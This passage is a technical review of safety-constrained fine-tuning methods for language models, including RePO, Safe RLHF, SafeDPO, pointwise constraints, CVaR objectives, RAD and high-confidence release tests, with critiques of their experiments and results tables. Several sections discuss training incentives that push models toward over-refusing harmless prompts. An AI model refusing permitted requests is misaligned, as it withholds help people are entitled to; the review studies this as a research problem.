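The Llama runs are closer to a controlled experiment. Peng and colleagues used the same prompts, scorers, KL weight, cost threshold, range for the penalty weight and number of passes over the data for both methods. But RePO's learning rate for the policy was 0.0000075, two and a half times Safe RLHF's 0.000003. With only one pass over the prompts, a higher rate can change the model much more. The difference in rates could help explain why RePO reached a lower average cost on Llama and seems to have made even its safe responses safer.

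The RePO run on Llama also multiplied rewards by 0.05 and left costs unchanged, so at a penalty weight of 1, one point of cost on an unsafe response offset 20 points of reward. The published settings for Safe RLHF don't include this scaling. If Safe RLHF used unscaled rewards, one point of cost offset only one point of reward at the same weight. A fair comparison would use the same scaling for both methods or tune each separately with equal effort.

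Results for Safe RLHF also vary widely between teams. In Peng and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average reward for both starting models. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a Safe RLHF model had a higher average reward than a model trained on reward alone (4.05 compared with 2.78) and won 79.4% of helpfulness comparisons with the starting model. Adding a constraint should not raise the average reward above what a model fully optimised for the same reward would achieve, so the model trained on reward alone was probably not fully optimised. Differences in tuning can evidently have effects as large as those these comparisons are meant to measure.

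Despite these problems, the finding that RePO outperforms Safe RLHF is fairly well supported. RePO ranked above Safe RLHF with two starting models and two judges, and the gap in the training logs is large over five seeds. It is much less clear how far rectification alone would lower the unsafe share. A run that kept Safe RLHF's settings and replaced only the cost with the rectified cost would give a better estimate.

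### Helpfulness and refusals

Peng and colleagues conclude that RePO improves safety without making the model less helpful. The higher average reward supports this for the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. If RePO had trained the model to answer everything with the same short refusal, the reward would probably have fallen. But a refusal may be the best response to many of these prompts, as in Du and colleagues' tests.

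On data of this kind, the reward partly measures safety too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* reports that a model trained on reward alone, with no penalty for harm, beat its starting model on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. A higher reward on sensitive prompts can therefore come from safer answers, so it does not show that the model is more useful for ordinary questions.

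GPT-4o's pairwise judgements do not separate safety from helpfulness. GPT-4o was instructed to rate harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail with a single overall score, and to "prioritize the harmlessness", so a model could win most of these comparisons by being safer even if it were less helpful. The safety grades also mix the two qualities, because GPT-4o was instructed to give higher scores to harmless responses that also follow the user's request.

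Wachi and colleagues had already noticed the problem in their early experiments, where GPT-4 rated some very safe models, including the second version of Beaver, as more helpful than the researchers did. They therefore moved the helpfulness test to harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues did not adopt this change, although they used Wachi and colleagues' model as a baseline.

Rewarding detail may also favour long answers. In one published example, a user asks for a baseball player's home address. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca declines in one sentence, citing privacy. The RePO version also declines, but takes about 160 words and adds advice about following the player on social media, a warning to protect one's own data and a disclaimer that a machine wrote the response. Both answers are safe, and many users would prefer the short one. One example cannot show how often this happens, and Peng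 and colleagues do not report response lengths.

The more important gap is that every test set concentrates on harmful or sensitive requests, and none measures over-refusal on harmless prompts. According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, safety compensation leaves "some responses being overly restrictive while others remain unsafe". The experiments test whether RePO reduces the number of unsafe responses, but not whether it makes the others less restrictive. Nothing in the cost scores suggests that it does. RePO's safe responses seem to have average costs as low as Safe RLHF's on Alpaca, and lower on Llama. If rectification had removed a strong tendency toward excessive caution, the costs of safe responses should have moved closer to zero, although a very low cost does not prove that a response is a refusal.

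### Old models and no independent replication

Both starting models, Alpaca-7B from 2023 and Llama 3.2-3B from 2024, are small and, by 2026 standards, old. More than half of their responses to the test prompts were unsafe before this training, so there was a lot of room for improvement. A current chat model has usually had extensive safety training, and its remaining unsafe responses may be rare, unusual or the result of deliberate attacks. With such a model, RePO would have far fewer examples of harm, because it learns about harm only from unsafe responses that appear in its batches. It would also depend more on the cost model's accuracy, because false alarms would make up a larger share of the responses it penalises.

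The results come from the revised version of the paper that Peng and colleagues posted in February 2025, and the abstract in the proceedings gives no new figures. No independent replication of RePO appears to have been published, and later work still uses the older baselines. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares its method with Safe RLHF and the starting model, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* includes Safe RLHF but not RePO. *BSO* (2026) tests Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on Llama 3.2 3B with about 27,000 training examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. Peng and colleagues used the same model and family of data, but *BSO* does not include RePO.

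## Experiments with other methods that constrain each example

RePO is one way to stop safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones. Other researchers have applied the same idea to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from written examples, and to training on preference pairs. If RePO's improvement comes from the constraint rather than from details of its algorithm, these methods should show a similar benefit.

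### A threshold for each training prompt

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, require the likelihood of a standard refusal to be above one threshold for every harmful training prompt and below another for every harmless one. Within those limits, training keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model on harmless instructions. The limit on harmless prompts directly forbids over-refusal, unlike RePO's constraint.

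The thresholds apply to the refusal's average log-probability per token. For harmful prompts, the researchers tested values including −0.24, which corresponds to a typical probability of 79% per token, or about 9% for a specific ten-token refusal. The limit for harmless prompts was −2, or about 14% per token.

Let v_i be the amount by which prompt i misses its threshold, so that v_i is negative when there is room to spare. The pointwise version replaces the single Lagrange multiplier of an average constraint with one for each prompt, μ_i, and adds a squared penalty of strength a, a combination known as an augmented Lagrangian. Prompt i then adds this amount to the loss:

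a·max(v_i + μ_i/(2a), 0)² − μ_i²/(4a)

The pressure to correct prompt i is max(μ_i + 2a·v_i, 0). After each visit to the prompt, μ_i rises if the prompt misses its threshold and falls if the prompt meets it with a margin.

Suppose the model beats the threshold for one harmful prompt by 0.3 and misses the threshold for another by 0.1. The average of v is −0.1, so the average constraint holds, but the pointwise version still pushes the model to improve on the second prompt.

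If the multipliers start at zero, the squared penalty supplies nearly all of that pressure under the published settings. With a = 1,000, a miss of 0.1 creates a pressure of 200 through the squared penalty. The multiplier's step size is 1, so the same miss raises μ_i by only 0.1 per visit, and training makes only ten passes over the data. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether to rectify violations before or after averaging them, which is also the main difference between RePO and an average constraint.

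A strict threshold can be a bad idea when a prompt is mislabelled or when the model can meet the threshold only by becoming much less helpful. Hounie and colleagues therefore add a "resilient" relaxation, which lets prompt i miss its threshold by u_i but adds a penalty of κ·u_i². The best u_i can be solved for directly, which leaves a squared penalty of strength aκ/(a + κ), where a is the strength without the relaxation. At a = 1,000 and κ = 20, the relaxed strength is 19.6, about fifty times weaker. The relaxation also shrinks the multipliers, which stops them from growing indefinitely on prompts whose thresholds the model can never meet.

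### How evenly the model refuses

Hounie and colleagues tested the method on Llama-7B, which they had first fine-tuned on 1,000 long instruction-and-answer examples. The harmful prompts came from three BeaverTails categories: violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations. The researchers kept only the examples that more than two annotators had labelled unanimously, about 12,000 in all, and held out 600 for testing.

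Pointwise constraints controlled the likelihood of refusal most evenly across test prompts. A fixed penalty, with the same weight for harmful and harmless prompts, made refusals of harmless prompts much less likely than necessary and left refusals of harmful ones too unlikely. An average constraint made refusals of harmful prompts more likely, but unevenly. In the worst 5% of test examples, constraint loss averaged 0.32 with the fixed penalty, 0.31 with the average constraint and 0.09 with pointwise constraints. On a harmful prompt, an improvement of 0.22 per token, the difference between the last two figures, makes a ten-token refusal about nine times as likely.

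For the finished models, the researchers counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They measured harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. To measure helpfulness, they used GPT-5.1 to compare the models' answers to ordinary instructions with the base model's answers on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that corrects for answer length. A win rate of 50% means a model is as helpful as the base model.

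| Method | Refusals of harmful prompts | Harmless responses | Win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Average constraint, threshold −0.32 | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Average constraint, threshold −0.28 | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average constraint, threshold −0.24 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Pointwise constraints | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed, κ = 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
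| Relaxed, κ = 10 | 49.3% | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Relaxed, κ = 5 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |
| SafeDPO, margin 2 | 36.0% | 40.6% | 24.9% |
| SafeDPO, margin 5 | 48.2% | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| SafeDPO, margin 10 | 74.7% | 78.6% | 15.7% |

The pointwise model and the model trained with the tightest average constraint were about equally safe, but the pointwise model was more helpful, with a win rate 3.8 points higher. The pointwise model was also safer than the average-constrained model with a similar win rate of about 45%, which refused only 70.0% of harmful prompts.

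Pointwise constraints still made the model less helpful, and the judge preferred the base model's answers 55% of the time. Relaxing the constraints made the model more helpful, but it refused fewer harmful prompts. At the most lenient settings, the average constraint did better. It refused 39.7% of harmful prompts with a win rate of 49.6%, while the most relaxed pointwise version refused 21.0% with a win rate of 49.9%. Results at intermediate settings were mixed. With κ = 20, the relaxed model refused more harmful prompts than the average constraint at −0.28 (73.0% vs. 70.0%) and had a higher win rate (46.8% vs. 44.2%), but fewer of its responses were harmless (76.6% vs. 88.0%).

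The 3.8-point gap is also uncertain. With 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, each win rate has a standard error of nearly two points from chance alone. A second set of results in the same paper, with error ranges, agrees with the table for the pointwise model but not for the model with the tightest average constraint. For that model, the share of harmless responses is 78%, plus or minus 30 points, compared with 96.4% in the table, and the KL divergence from the base model is 5, compared with 0.17. This may be because training with the average constraint was unstable, in which case the model's 41.2% win rate may not be typical.

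In an earlier, failed attempt, the same researchers trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Pointwise constraints changed the likelihoods of unsafe responses on the training examples but hardly changed them on held-out ones. The researchers then switched to the BeaverTails examples with unanimous labels. A limit on each training example carries over to new prompts only if the model generalises, and using only examples with unanimous labels removes many borderline prompts, where generalising is hardest.

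### The same comparison outside safety

Hounie and colleagues also trained a model to rank search results, which shows compensation more clearly. For each query, the model scored one correct passage and nine wrong ones. The constraint required the correct passage to score higher than each wrong one by a margin, while the objective favoured short passages. With an average limit of 50, the model met the constraint with 59 points to spare on average, but missed it by 112 points in the worst 5% of cases. Raising the limit to 100 increased the average surplus to 155 points, but the shortfall in the worst cases also grew, to 144. This supports the view that a tighter average limit may do little for the worst examples.

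The two kinds of model produce scores on very different scales, so these gaps exaggerate the difference in quality. Their rankings are easier to compare. The best pointwise model put the correct passage in its top three for 90% of queries, compared with at most 81% for five average-constrained models. Larger fixed penalties also left that figure at 81% or below. But the average miss in the worst 5% of cases fell from 224 points with the smallest penalty to 21 with the largest, which contradicts the paper's claim that larger penalties leave severe violations largely unchanged.

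In a third task, a small Llama model had to choose between calling a software tool, asking for missing information and saying that it could not help. Training with pointwise constraints, which apply to each example, gave an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 78.5%, compared with 74.8% for an average constraint. CPO, a preference-training method with no pointwise constraints, scored higher, at 80.1%.

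### SafeDPO: reordering pairs by safety

SafeDPO aims for the every-response constraint without a cost model or reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues start from the flat charge P on every unsafe response. With U(x,y) again equal to one for an unsafe response and zero for a safe one, the best policy for a given charge is

π_P(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((R(x,y) − P·U(x,y))/β)

As P grows, the factor exp(−P/β) drives the probability of every unsafe response to zero, which leaves the best policy under the every-response constraint.

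To train toward that policy from preference pairs, one can treat R − P·U as the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a safe response then beats an unsafe one with probability σ(R_safe − R_unsafe + P). In the running example, compliance with the harmful prompt has a 3-point lead in reward, so annotators judging helpfulness alone would prefer the refusal only 5% of the time. With P = 10, the refusal would win 99.9% of the time, and in the limit it always wins. SafeDPO builds this result into the data:

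1. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them so that the safe response becomes the preferred one.
2. If both responses are unsafe, drop the pair, because the target policy gives neither of them.
3. Leave all other pairs as they are.

It then applies DPO to the new pairs, with one addition. Let y_w be the preferred response after reordering and y_l the other one, and let

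g = β·log[π(y_w|x)·π_ref(y_l|x) / (π(y_l|x)·π_ref(y_w|x))]

The quantity g measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred response. When both responses are safe, the loss is −log σ(g), as in ordinary DPO. When one is safe and the other is unsafe, the loss is −log σ(g − Δ), where Δ is a margin.

The strength of the push on a safe-unsafe pair is σ(Δ − g). Without a margin, it falls from 0.5 at the start of training, when g is zero, to 0.007 when g reaches 5. With a margin of 5, it falls from 0.99 to 0.5 over the same range. Training with the margin therefore separates safe and unsafe responses more widely. The margin does not change the ideal solution, because the safe response is preferred in every such pair and the loss keeps falling as g grows, with or without a margin.

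*BSO* shows that the margin also follows from the penalised policy. Dividing the formula for π_P at one response by the formula at another cancels the normalising factor and gives the difference in reward. Substituting this difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the SafeDPO loss, with P as the margin. Without swapping, however, a large P would help little. At P = 10, a pair with an unsafe winner would start with a push of only 0.00005, and toward the unsafe response. Swapping the responses makes the pair useful, and a moderate margin then avoids the numerical problems of a very large P.

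SafeDPO, like RePO, chooses between two safe responses only by helpfulness, so being even safer earns no credit. But it learns only from recorded responses, so it cannot correct unsafe ones that the model starts to give during training. It also treats mild and severe harm alike. Finally, it drops pairs in which both responses are unsafe, which may remove some of the prompts where the model most needs training.

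### Conflicting results for SafeDPO

On PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO made models much safer while keeping helpfulness competitive with other methods, and that it worked on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Hounie and colleagues found that its helpfulness was not competitive, with win rates between 15.7% and 32.3%.

Hounie and colleagues call their baseline "Safe-DPO", but they cite Kim and colleagues' paper and vary the margin, so the baseline is SafeDPO. Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, use the name "Safe-DPO" for ordinary DPO on pairs of safer and less safe responses, with no margin and no separate ranking for helpfulness. They applied it and several related methods to Falcon 11B, and safety scores rose from 57.64% to as high as 99.90%, though mathematical ability declined.

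SafeDPO's poor results may be due more to the training settings than to the method itself. Hounie and colleagues trained every method for ten passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0005, although DPO usually needs a much lower rate. The only SafeDPO setting they varied was the margin. The results also varied widely. At a margin of 10, 78.6% of responses were harmless in one table and 47%, plus or minus 30 points, in another.

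*BSO* is more sympathetic to SafeDPO, which it treats as one of a family of losses with the same ideal policy. In experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, the paper reports a consistently better balance of safety and helpfulness for its own loss. Since both losses have the same ideal policy, any such gain would come from how training weights the pairs, not from a different constraint.

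With q = exp(Δ − g), SafeDPO gives a safe-unsafe pair a weight of q/(1 + q), which never exceeds one. *BSO*'s default weight is (q^(1+k) + q^(−k))/c, where k and c are settings. With k = 0.5 and c = 4, the two weights are equal at q = 1. For a margin of 2 at the start of training, SafeDPO's weight is 0.88 and *BSO*'s is 5.1, so the *BSO* loss pushes much harder on pairs the model has not yet learned. But the formula also implies that *BSO*'s weight grows again on pairs the model has learned well. At q = 0.01, it is 2.5, while SafeDPO's is 0.01. With no opposing pairs to counteract this, the *BSO* loss could keep pushing safe and unsafe responses apart long after further separation is useful.

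### A fixed penalty and a new cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces Safe RLHF's moving multiplier with a fixed-weight penalty on excess average cost, so the weight doesn't have to build up after a violation. It also replaces the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe/unsafe labels, not on rankings of responses.

The classifier is a version of Llama 2 7B with its last six layers retrained on 2,500 labelled prompt-response pairs. The examples include jailbreaks and harmless answers that contain alarming words. Annotators labelled a response unsafe if it could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's apparent intent. The classifier outputs a score between zero and one, and a response scoring below 0.5 counts as safe.

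One experiment separates the two changes by training a model with each combination. Human evaluators then judged one response to each test prompt.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

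The fixed penalty alone raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 points, and the classifier alone raised it by 11.3. Together they raised it by 29.6 points, 12 more than the sum of their separate gains. The fixed penalty was therefore much more useful with a better cost model. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts or error ranges for this test. The prompts also came from the same curated collection as the classifier's training data, which probably favours the classifier.

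Neither training objective limits individual responses, so the 6.3-point gain is not direct evidence for limiting them. But in practice, training estimates the average from a batch, so the smaller the batch, the closer the fixed penalty comes to RePO's. With one response per batch, the two penalties would be the same.

The classifier may also reduce compensation. Safe RLHF's cost model can give a very safe response a cost of −10 or lower, which offsets a lot of harm in other responses. With the classifier and a limit of 0.5, no response can be more than 0.5 below the limit. A good answer to a harmless question and a refusal may both score close to zero, which would leave little bonus for refusing. That would help explain the sharp rise in the share of responses that were both safe and helpful. If so, changing the cost model has some of the same effect as rectification, and the experiment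 separates the two less cleanly than it appears to in the table.

In a further test, the classifier was trained on Safe RLHF's own data and compared with the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples from that dataset's test set. The classifier correctly labelled 444 of 466 safe responses and 526 of 534 unsafe ones. The Safe RLHF cost model correctly labelled every unsafe response but only 44 of the safe ones, for an overall accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues had reported at least about 85% on their test data. A difference in the model version, input format or cut-off seems a more likely cause of the discrepancy, since unfamiliar jailbreaks cannot explain it here.

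A fixed weight removes the multiplier's update, but someone still has to find a good value. When the researchers let the weight vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks were still unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, the classifier placed all responses in the safe region, but many became much less helpful.

Human evaluators compared responses to 1,172 prompts and found the full method's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 677, more harmful on 455, and tied on 40. The comparison with SACPO was much closer, at 554 to 509 with 109 ties. In another test, the new classifier classed 106 of the full method's 120 jailbreak responses as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. Using that classifier as the judge favours the model trained with it.

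### What "certifiable" covers

The certificate in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is a theorem that bounds how far the best policy's average cost can exceed the limit. It does not show that training finds that policy, that the classifier is right, or that any particular response is safe.

The bound is also loose at practical settings. If rewards lie between −10 and 10 and the penalty weight is 30, the paper's formula allows the average cost to exceed the limit by up to 0.33. With a limit of 0.5, the average could reach 0.83, and the maximum possible cost is 1. Correcting the formula for the full range of rewards raises the permitted excess to 0.67. The bound on the average is then 1.17, which is above the maximum and so excludes no possible value.

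A separate guarantee does apply to individual responses. The model writes several candidates and selects the one with the highest R − λ·max(C − d, 0), where d is the limit. If at least one candidate is safe and λ is large enough, the selected response cannot exceed the limit by more than a chosen amount. This guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, so people may still judge a selected response unsafe. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the 80 selected responses safe, compared with 49 when the candidates came from Safe RLHF.

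### Which comparisons isolate the form of the limit

A fair test of per-prompt limits compares two models that differ only in whether training lets safe responses to some prompts offset violations on others. None of these experiments isolates that difference perfectly, but some come closer than others.

| Method | What it limits | Credit for making a safe example safer | Closest comparison with an average limit |
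|---|---|---|---|
| RePO | Cost of each sampled response | No | Safe RLHF, with several other differences |
| Pointwise fine-tuning | Likelihood of refusal for each training prompt | Little or none past the threshold | Same method with an average limit |
| SafeDPO and *BSO* | Unsafe label of each recorded response | No | SACPO, which trains in two stages |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Average cost | Yes, while the average exceeds the limit | None, since both objectives use an average |

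Pointwise fine-tuning provides the closest comparison. Hounie and colleagues used the same data, starting model, learning rate and squared-penalty strength for the average and per-example limits. The results support the claim that averaging leaves some examples far from meeting the limit, though the evidence is stronger in the ranking task than in the safety task. In the safety task, the per-example limit modestly increased helpfulness at almost the same refusal rate, whereas RePO's main reported gain was fewer unsafe responses.

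The difference partly reflects what each method constrains. Hounie and colleagues train the model to give a standard refusal to every harmful prompt, so both forms of the limit can bring the refusal rate to nearly 100% on prompts like those in training. RePO scores any response the model writes, including cautious answers that help without causing harm. Pointwise fine-tuning cannot show whether a limit on each response would preserve such answers, because on harmful prompts it rewards only the refusal.

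## Limits on the worst responses and limits with a confidence level

A developer who finds an average limit too loose has alternatives to forbidding every unsafe response, which RePO and SafeDPO try to do. Training can limit the average cost of only the worst responses, or compare the model's whole distribution of costs with another model's. The developer can also require the model to pass a statistical test before release.

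### Four measures of the same ten costs

Suppose ten responses from a model have these costs:

−8, −8, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, 1, 5, 10

The table gives four measures of harm for this list. For each measure, the last column shows a change to the list that would leave that measure the same.

| Measure | Value | A change that makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −2 | Raise the 10 to 30 and lower both −8s to −18 |
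| Unsafe share | 30% | Raise the 10 to 100 |
| Mean rectified cost | 1.6 | Replace 1, 5 and 10 with 0, 0 and 16 |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 7.5 | Raise the other eight costs to 5 |

The list meets an average limit of zero with 2 points to spare, although three of the ten responses are unsafe. The unsafe share counts those three but doesn't measure how harmful they are. The mean rectified cost includes severity, but it can be the same for several mild violations as for one serious one. The mean of the worst fifth reflects serious violations, but it gives no information about the other 80% of responses except that none is worse than those in the worst fifth.

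This last measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction a of responses, here with a = 0.2. A second formula for CVaR is more useful in training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give it for rewards, and for costs it becomes

CVaR_a(C) = min over η of {η + (1/a)·E[max(C − η, 0)]}

For the list, any η between 1 and 5 gives 7.5, and an η of zero gives 8, which is the mean rectified cost divided by a. CVaR therefore also rectifies costs, but its threshold moves with the model's responses, while RePO's stays at zero. The formula shows that CVaR can't exceed the mean rectified cost divided by a, so reducing rectified cost limits the harm in the worst responses too.

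The fraction a determines how strict the limit is. At a = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as a shrinks toward zero, a limit on CVaR approaches the every-response constraint. A limit of zero on the worst fifth keeps the share of unsafe responses below 20%, because if every response in the worst fifth were unsafe, their average cost would be positive. Safe responses within the worst fifth can still offset unsafe ones, however. If one response in ten has a cost of 5 and the rest have a cost of −5, the worst fifth averages zero.

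### Training on the worst responses to each prompt

Liu and colleagues use CVaR as an objective, not as a limit on cost. They maximise

E_x[CVaR_a(G(x,Y))], with G(x,y) = R(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

where CVaR now means the average over the fraction a of responses with the lowest G. They calculate it for each prompt separately and then average over prompts. Because there is no limit to meet, a good result on one prompt never makes a bad result on another acceptable.

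An earlier method, Risk-Averse RLHF, ranks sampled responses and trains on the lowest-scoring ones. Liu and colleagues instead train a small network to predict the threshold η for each prompt. They also give the language model the fraction a as an input, so a user can choose how cautious the model should be without retraining it.

One test used prompts from the Safe RLHF project and Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Before Risk-Averse RLHF, the worst fifth of responses had an average cost of 2.83. Training on the worst 90% of responses, which is close to ordinary average training, reduced that to −5.57, and training on the worst 10% reduced it to −8.48. For the worst 80% of responses, the two versions had much closer average costs, at −8.74 and −9.14. The adjustable model reached −8.54 for the worst fifth.

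This comparison is fairly clean because the two Risk-Averse RLHF models differed only in the fraction used for training. It supports the claim that training on the average can leave the worst responses much worse than they need to be. But the task rewarded only low harm, so a model could do well by refusing everything or writing harmless nonsense. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they evaluated mainly with reward and cost models and that human judgements would be valuable.

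### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compares the trained model's costs with those of the reference model from which training starts. Let Q(q) be the cost at quantile q, which a share q of responses do not exceed. The reference model's costs have first-order stochastic dominance over the trained model's if

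Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1

With two lists of equal length, one can check this by sorting both and comparing them rank by rank. If the trained model's cost is not higher at any rank, the model is at least as good on all four measures in the table. But it may still be unsafe. For example, lowering every cost in the list by half a point satisfies dominance but leaves three unsafe responses.

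Many pairs of distributions satisfy dominance in neither direction, so RAD replaces the strict condition with a measure of improvement:

L = ∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq, with the requirement L ≥ κ

This adds up the improvements across quantiles and leaves out any quantile at which the trained model is worse. Suppose the ten costs belong to the reference model, and training lowers the seven safe costs by 20 points each but raises the cost of 10 to 60. L is then 14, which satisfies a requirement of κ = 10, even though the mean of the worst fifth has risen from 7.5 to 32.5. The mean cost has fallen by only 9, so the model would not meet a limit requiring the mean to fall by 10.

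In this basic form, RAD's constraint is therefore looser than the corresponding average limit. L is always at least as large as the fall in average cost, so any model that lowers the average by κ also satisfies L ≥ κ. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee holds only if no quantile gets worse, and says that any worsening typically approaches zero near the end of training. Limiting the worsening directly would make this assumption unnecessary.

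RAD can also give quantiles different weights, w(q), by multiplying each gap in L by its weight. These weights link it to spectral risk measures, which have the form

ρ_w(C) = ∫ w(q)·Q(q) dq

where the weights are never negative, never fall as q rises and integrate to one. Equal weights give the mean. Giving all the weight equally to the worst fraction gives CVaR. The weights w(q) = 2q rise steadily toward the worst responses and give 0.98 for the ten costs, so a list that passes an average limit of zero fails this one. With w(q) = 3q², the result is 2.83. If no quantile gets worse, a weighted improvement of κ guarantees that the corresponding risk measure falls by at least κ.

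RAD pools costs over prompts, so even exact dominance does not determine which prompts receive harmful responses. Its cost distribution comes from drawing a random prompt, drawing a response to it and recording only the cost. Suppose the reference model's costs are 5 on prompt A and −3 on prompt B, and the trained model's are −4 on A and 4 on B. Sorted from lowest to highest, the reference model's costs are −3 and 5, and the trained model's are −4 and 4. The trained model's cost is lower at each position, so dominance holds in full, but the response to prompt B has gone from safe to unsafe.

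### How RAD turns the comparison into training

Training on L requires knowing how each response affects the quantiles. RAD uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible:

1. The model writes two responses to each prompt in a batch, and the cost model scores them. RAD pools the scores and calculates their quantiles, which it compares with those of the reference model.
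2. RAD treats each set of quantiles as a row of equal weights and looks for the cheapest way to move one row onto the other. Moving a weight from a trained-model cost c to a reference cost c′ costs max(c′ − c, 0). Matching the two rows in sorted order is a cheapest plan, and its total cost is L.
3. A small entropy term makes the total change smoothly as the quantiles move. Sinkhorn iterations find the new plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix until their sums are correct. The plan shows how sensitive the total is to each quantile.
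4. Each response receives its reward, minus the KL penalty, plus a bonus for every quantile at or above its own cost. A Lagrange multiplier scales the bonus and rises when the improvement is smaller than κ.

With equal weights, a response with a cost of −8 can receive a bonus for all ten quantiles in the example, while a response with a cost of 10 can receive a bonus for only one. Training therefore still rewards making safe responses safer, which can encourage refusals of harmless prompts. CVaR weights on the worst tenth remove most of this incentive because responses with costs of −8 and −2 receive about the same bonus.

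The formula for L creates a weakness in step 3. Without the smoothing, a quantile at which the trained model is worse than the reference model has no effect on L, so it earns no bonus and the constraint does not correct it. RAD also leaves out the density of costs around each quantile because it is unknown, so the bonus depends on a response's rank rather than the size of its cost.

### What the RAD experiments found

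The experiments started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and used BeaverTails preferences to train the reward and cost models. RAD had to improve by κ = 10. The starting model's average cost was close to zero, so the researchers gave Safe RLHF an average limit of −10 for comparison. They trained each version with three random seeds and measured the safe shares with the cost model on the BeaverTails test prompts. In a second test, GPT-4o-mini compared answers to harmful prompts from HarmBench, which was not used in training.

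| Model | Safe share | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, single quantile | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR (worst tenth) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
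| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

The CVaR version provides the best evidence that the average can be misleading. It gave unsafe responses 3% of the time, compared with 7% for Safe RLHF, even though its average cost had fallen about 8% less from the starting model's level. The reward model rated its responses as less helpful than Safe RLHF's, but rated those of the Wang, power and exponential versions as about equally helpful to Safe RLHF's.

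The paper concludes that RAD consistently produces more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but RAD's equal-weight and single-quantile versions had lower average safe shares. This suggests that any benefit comes mainly from emphasising the worst responses rather than from comparing distributions as such. RAD also used a different training algorithm from Safe RLHF, so comparing RAD's versions with each other is more informative. Switching from equal weights to CVaR weights raised the safe share by 5 points, about as much as the equal-weight version varied between seeds.

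The HarmBench results show the same pattern, with the clearest leads for the power and exponential weights. But win rates for some versions varied by 7 to 11 points between seeds, so the ranking of the weightings is uncertain.

### A safety test before release

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) addresses the possibility that a model meets its limit on the sampled prompts but would fail on others from the same source. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, from the same university as RAD, sets aside some prompts before training. After training, the cost model scores the new model's responses to those prompts, and the model passes if

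C̄ + t·s/√m ≤ τ

where C̄ is the average cost of the m responses, s is their standard deviation, τ is the limit, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. In the experiments the permitted chance of failure, δ, was 10%, which makes t about 1.28 for a large sample. If the model fails the test, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the base model.

With only the ten costs from the example, the left side is 0.54, so the model fails a limit of zero even though its average is −2. With 4,000 responses in the same proportions, the left side is −1.89 and the model passes, although 1,200 of the responses are unsafe. A larger sample gives more certainty about the average, but it does not give more weight to the 30% of responses that are unsafe.

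The theorem behind the test covers E[C(x,y)] − τ, the average cost over prompts and responses minus the limit, so HC-RLHF controls sampling error but still permits safety compensation. The theorem assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of responses, and that prompts come from the same distribution before and after release. According to the paper, the guarantee can weaken if users rephrase harmful requests or make them more often.

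The 10% applies to all runs of the procedure, including those that return no model. If every trained model were slightly over the limit, up to 10% of them could still pass, and every released model would be unsafe on average. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares guarantees of this kind with conformal methods, which limit an expected value. It finds that neither is better in every respect, because the expected-value bounds are tighter on average but allow occasional violations.

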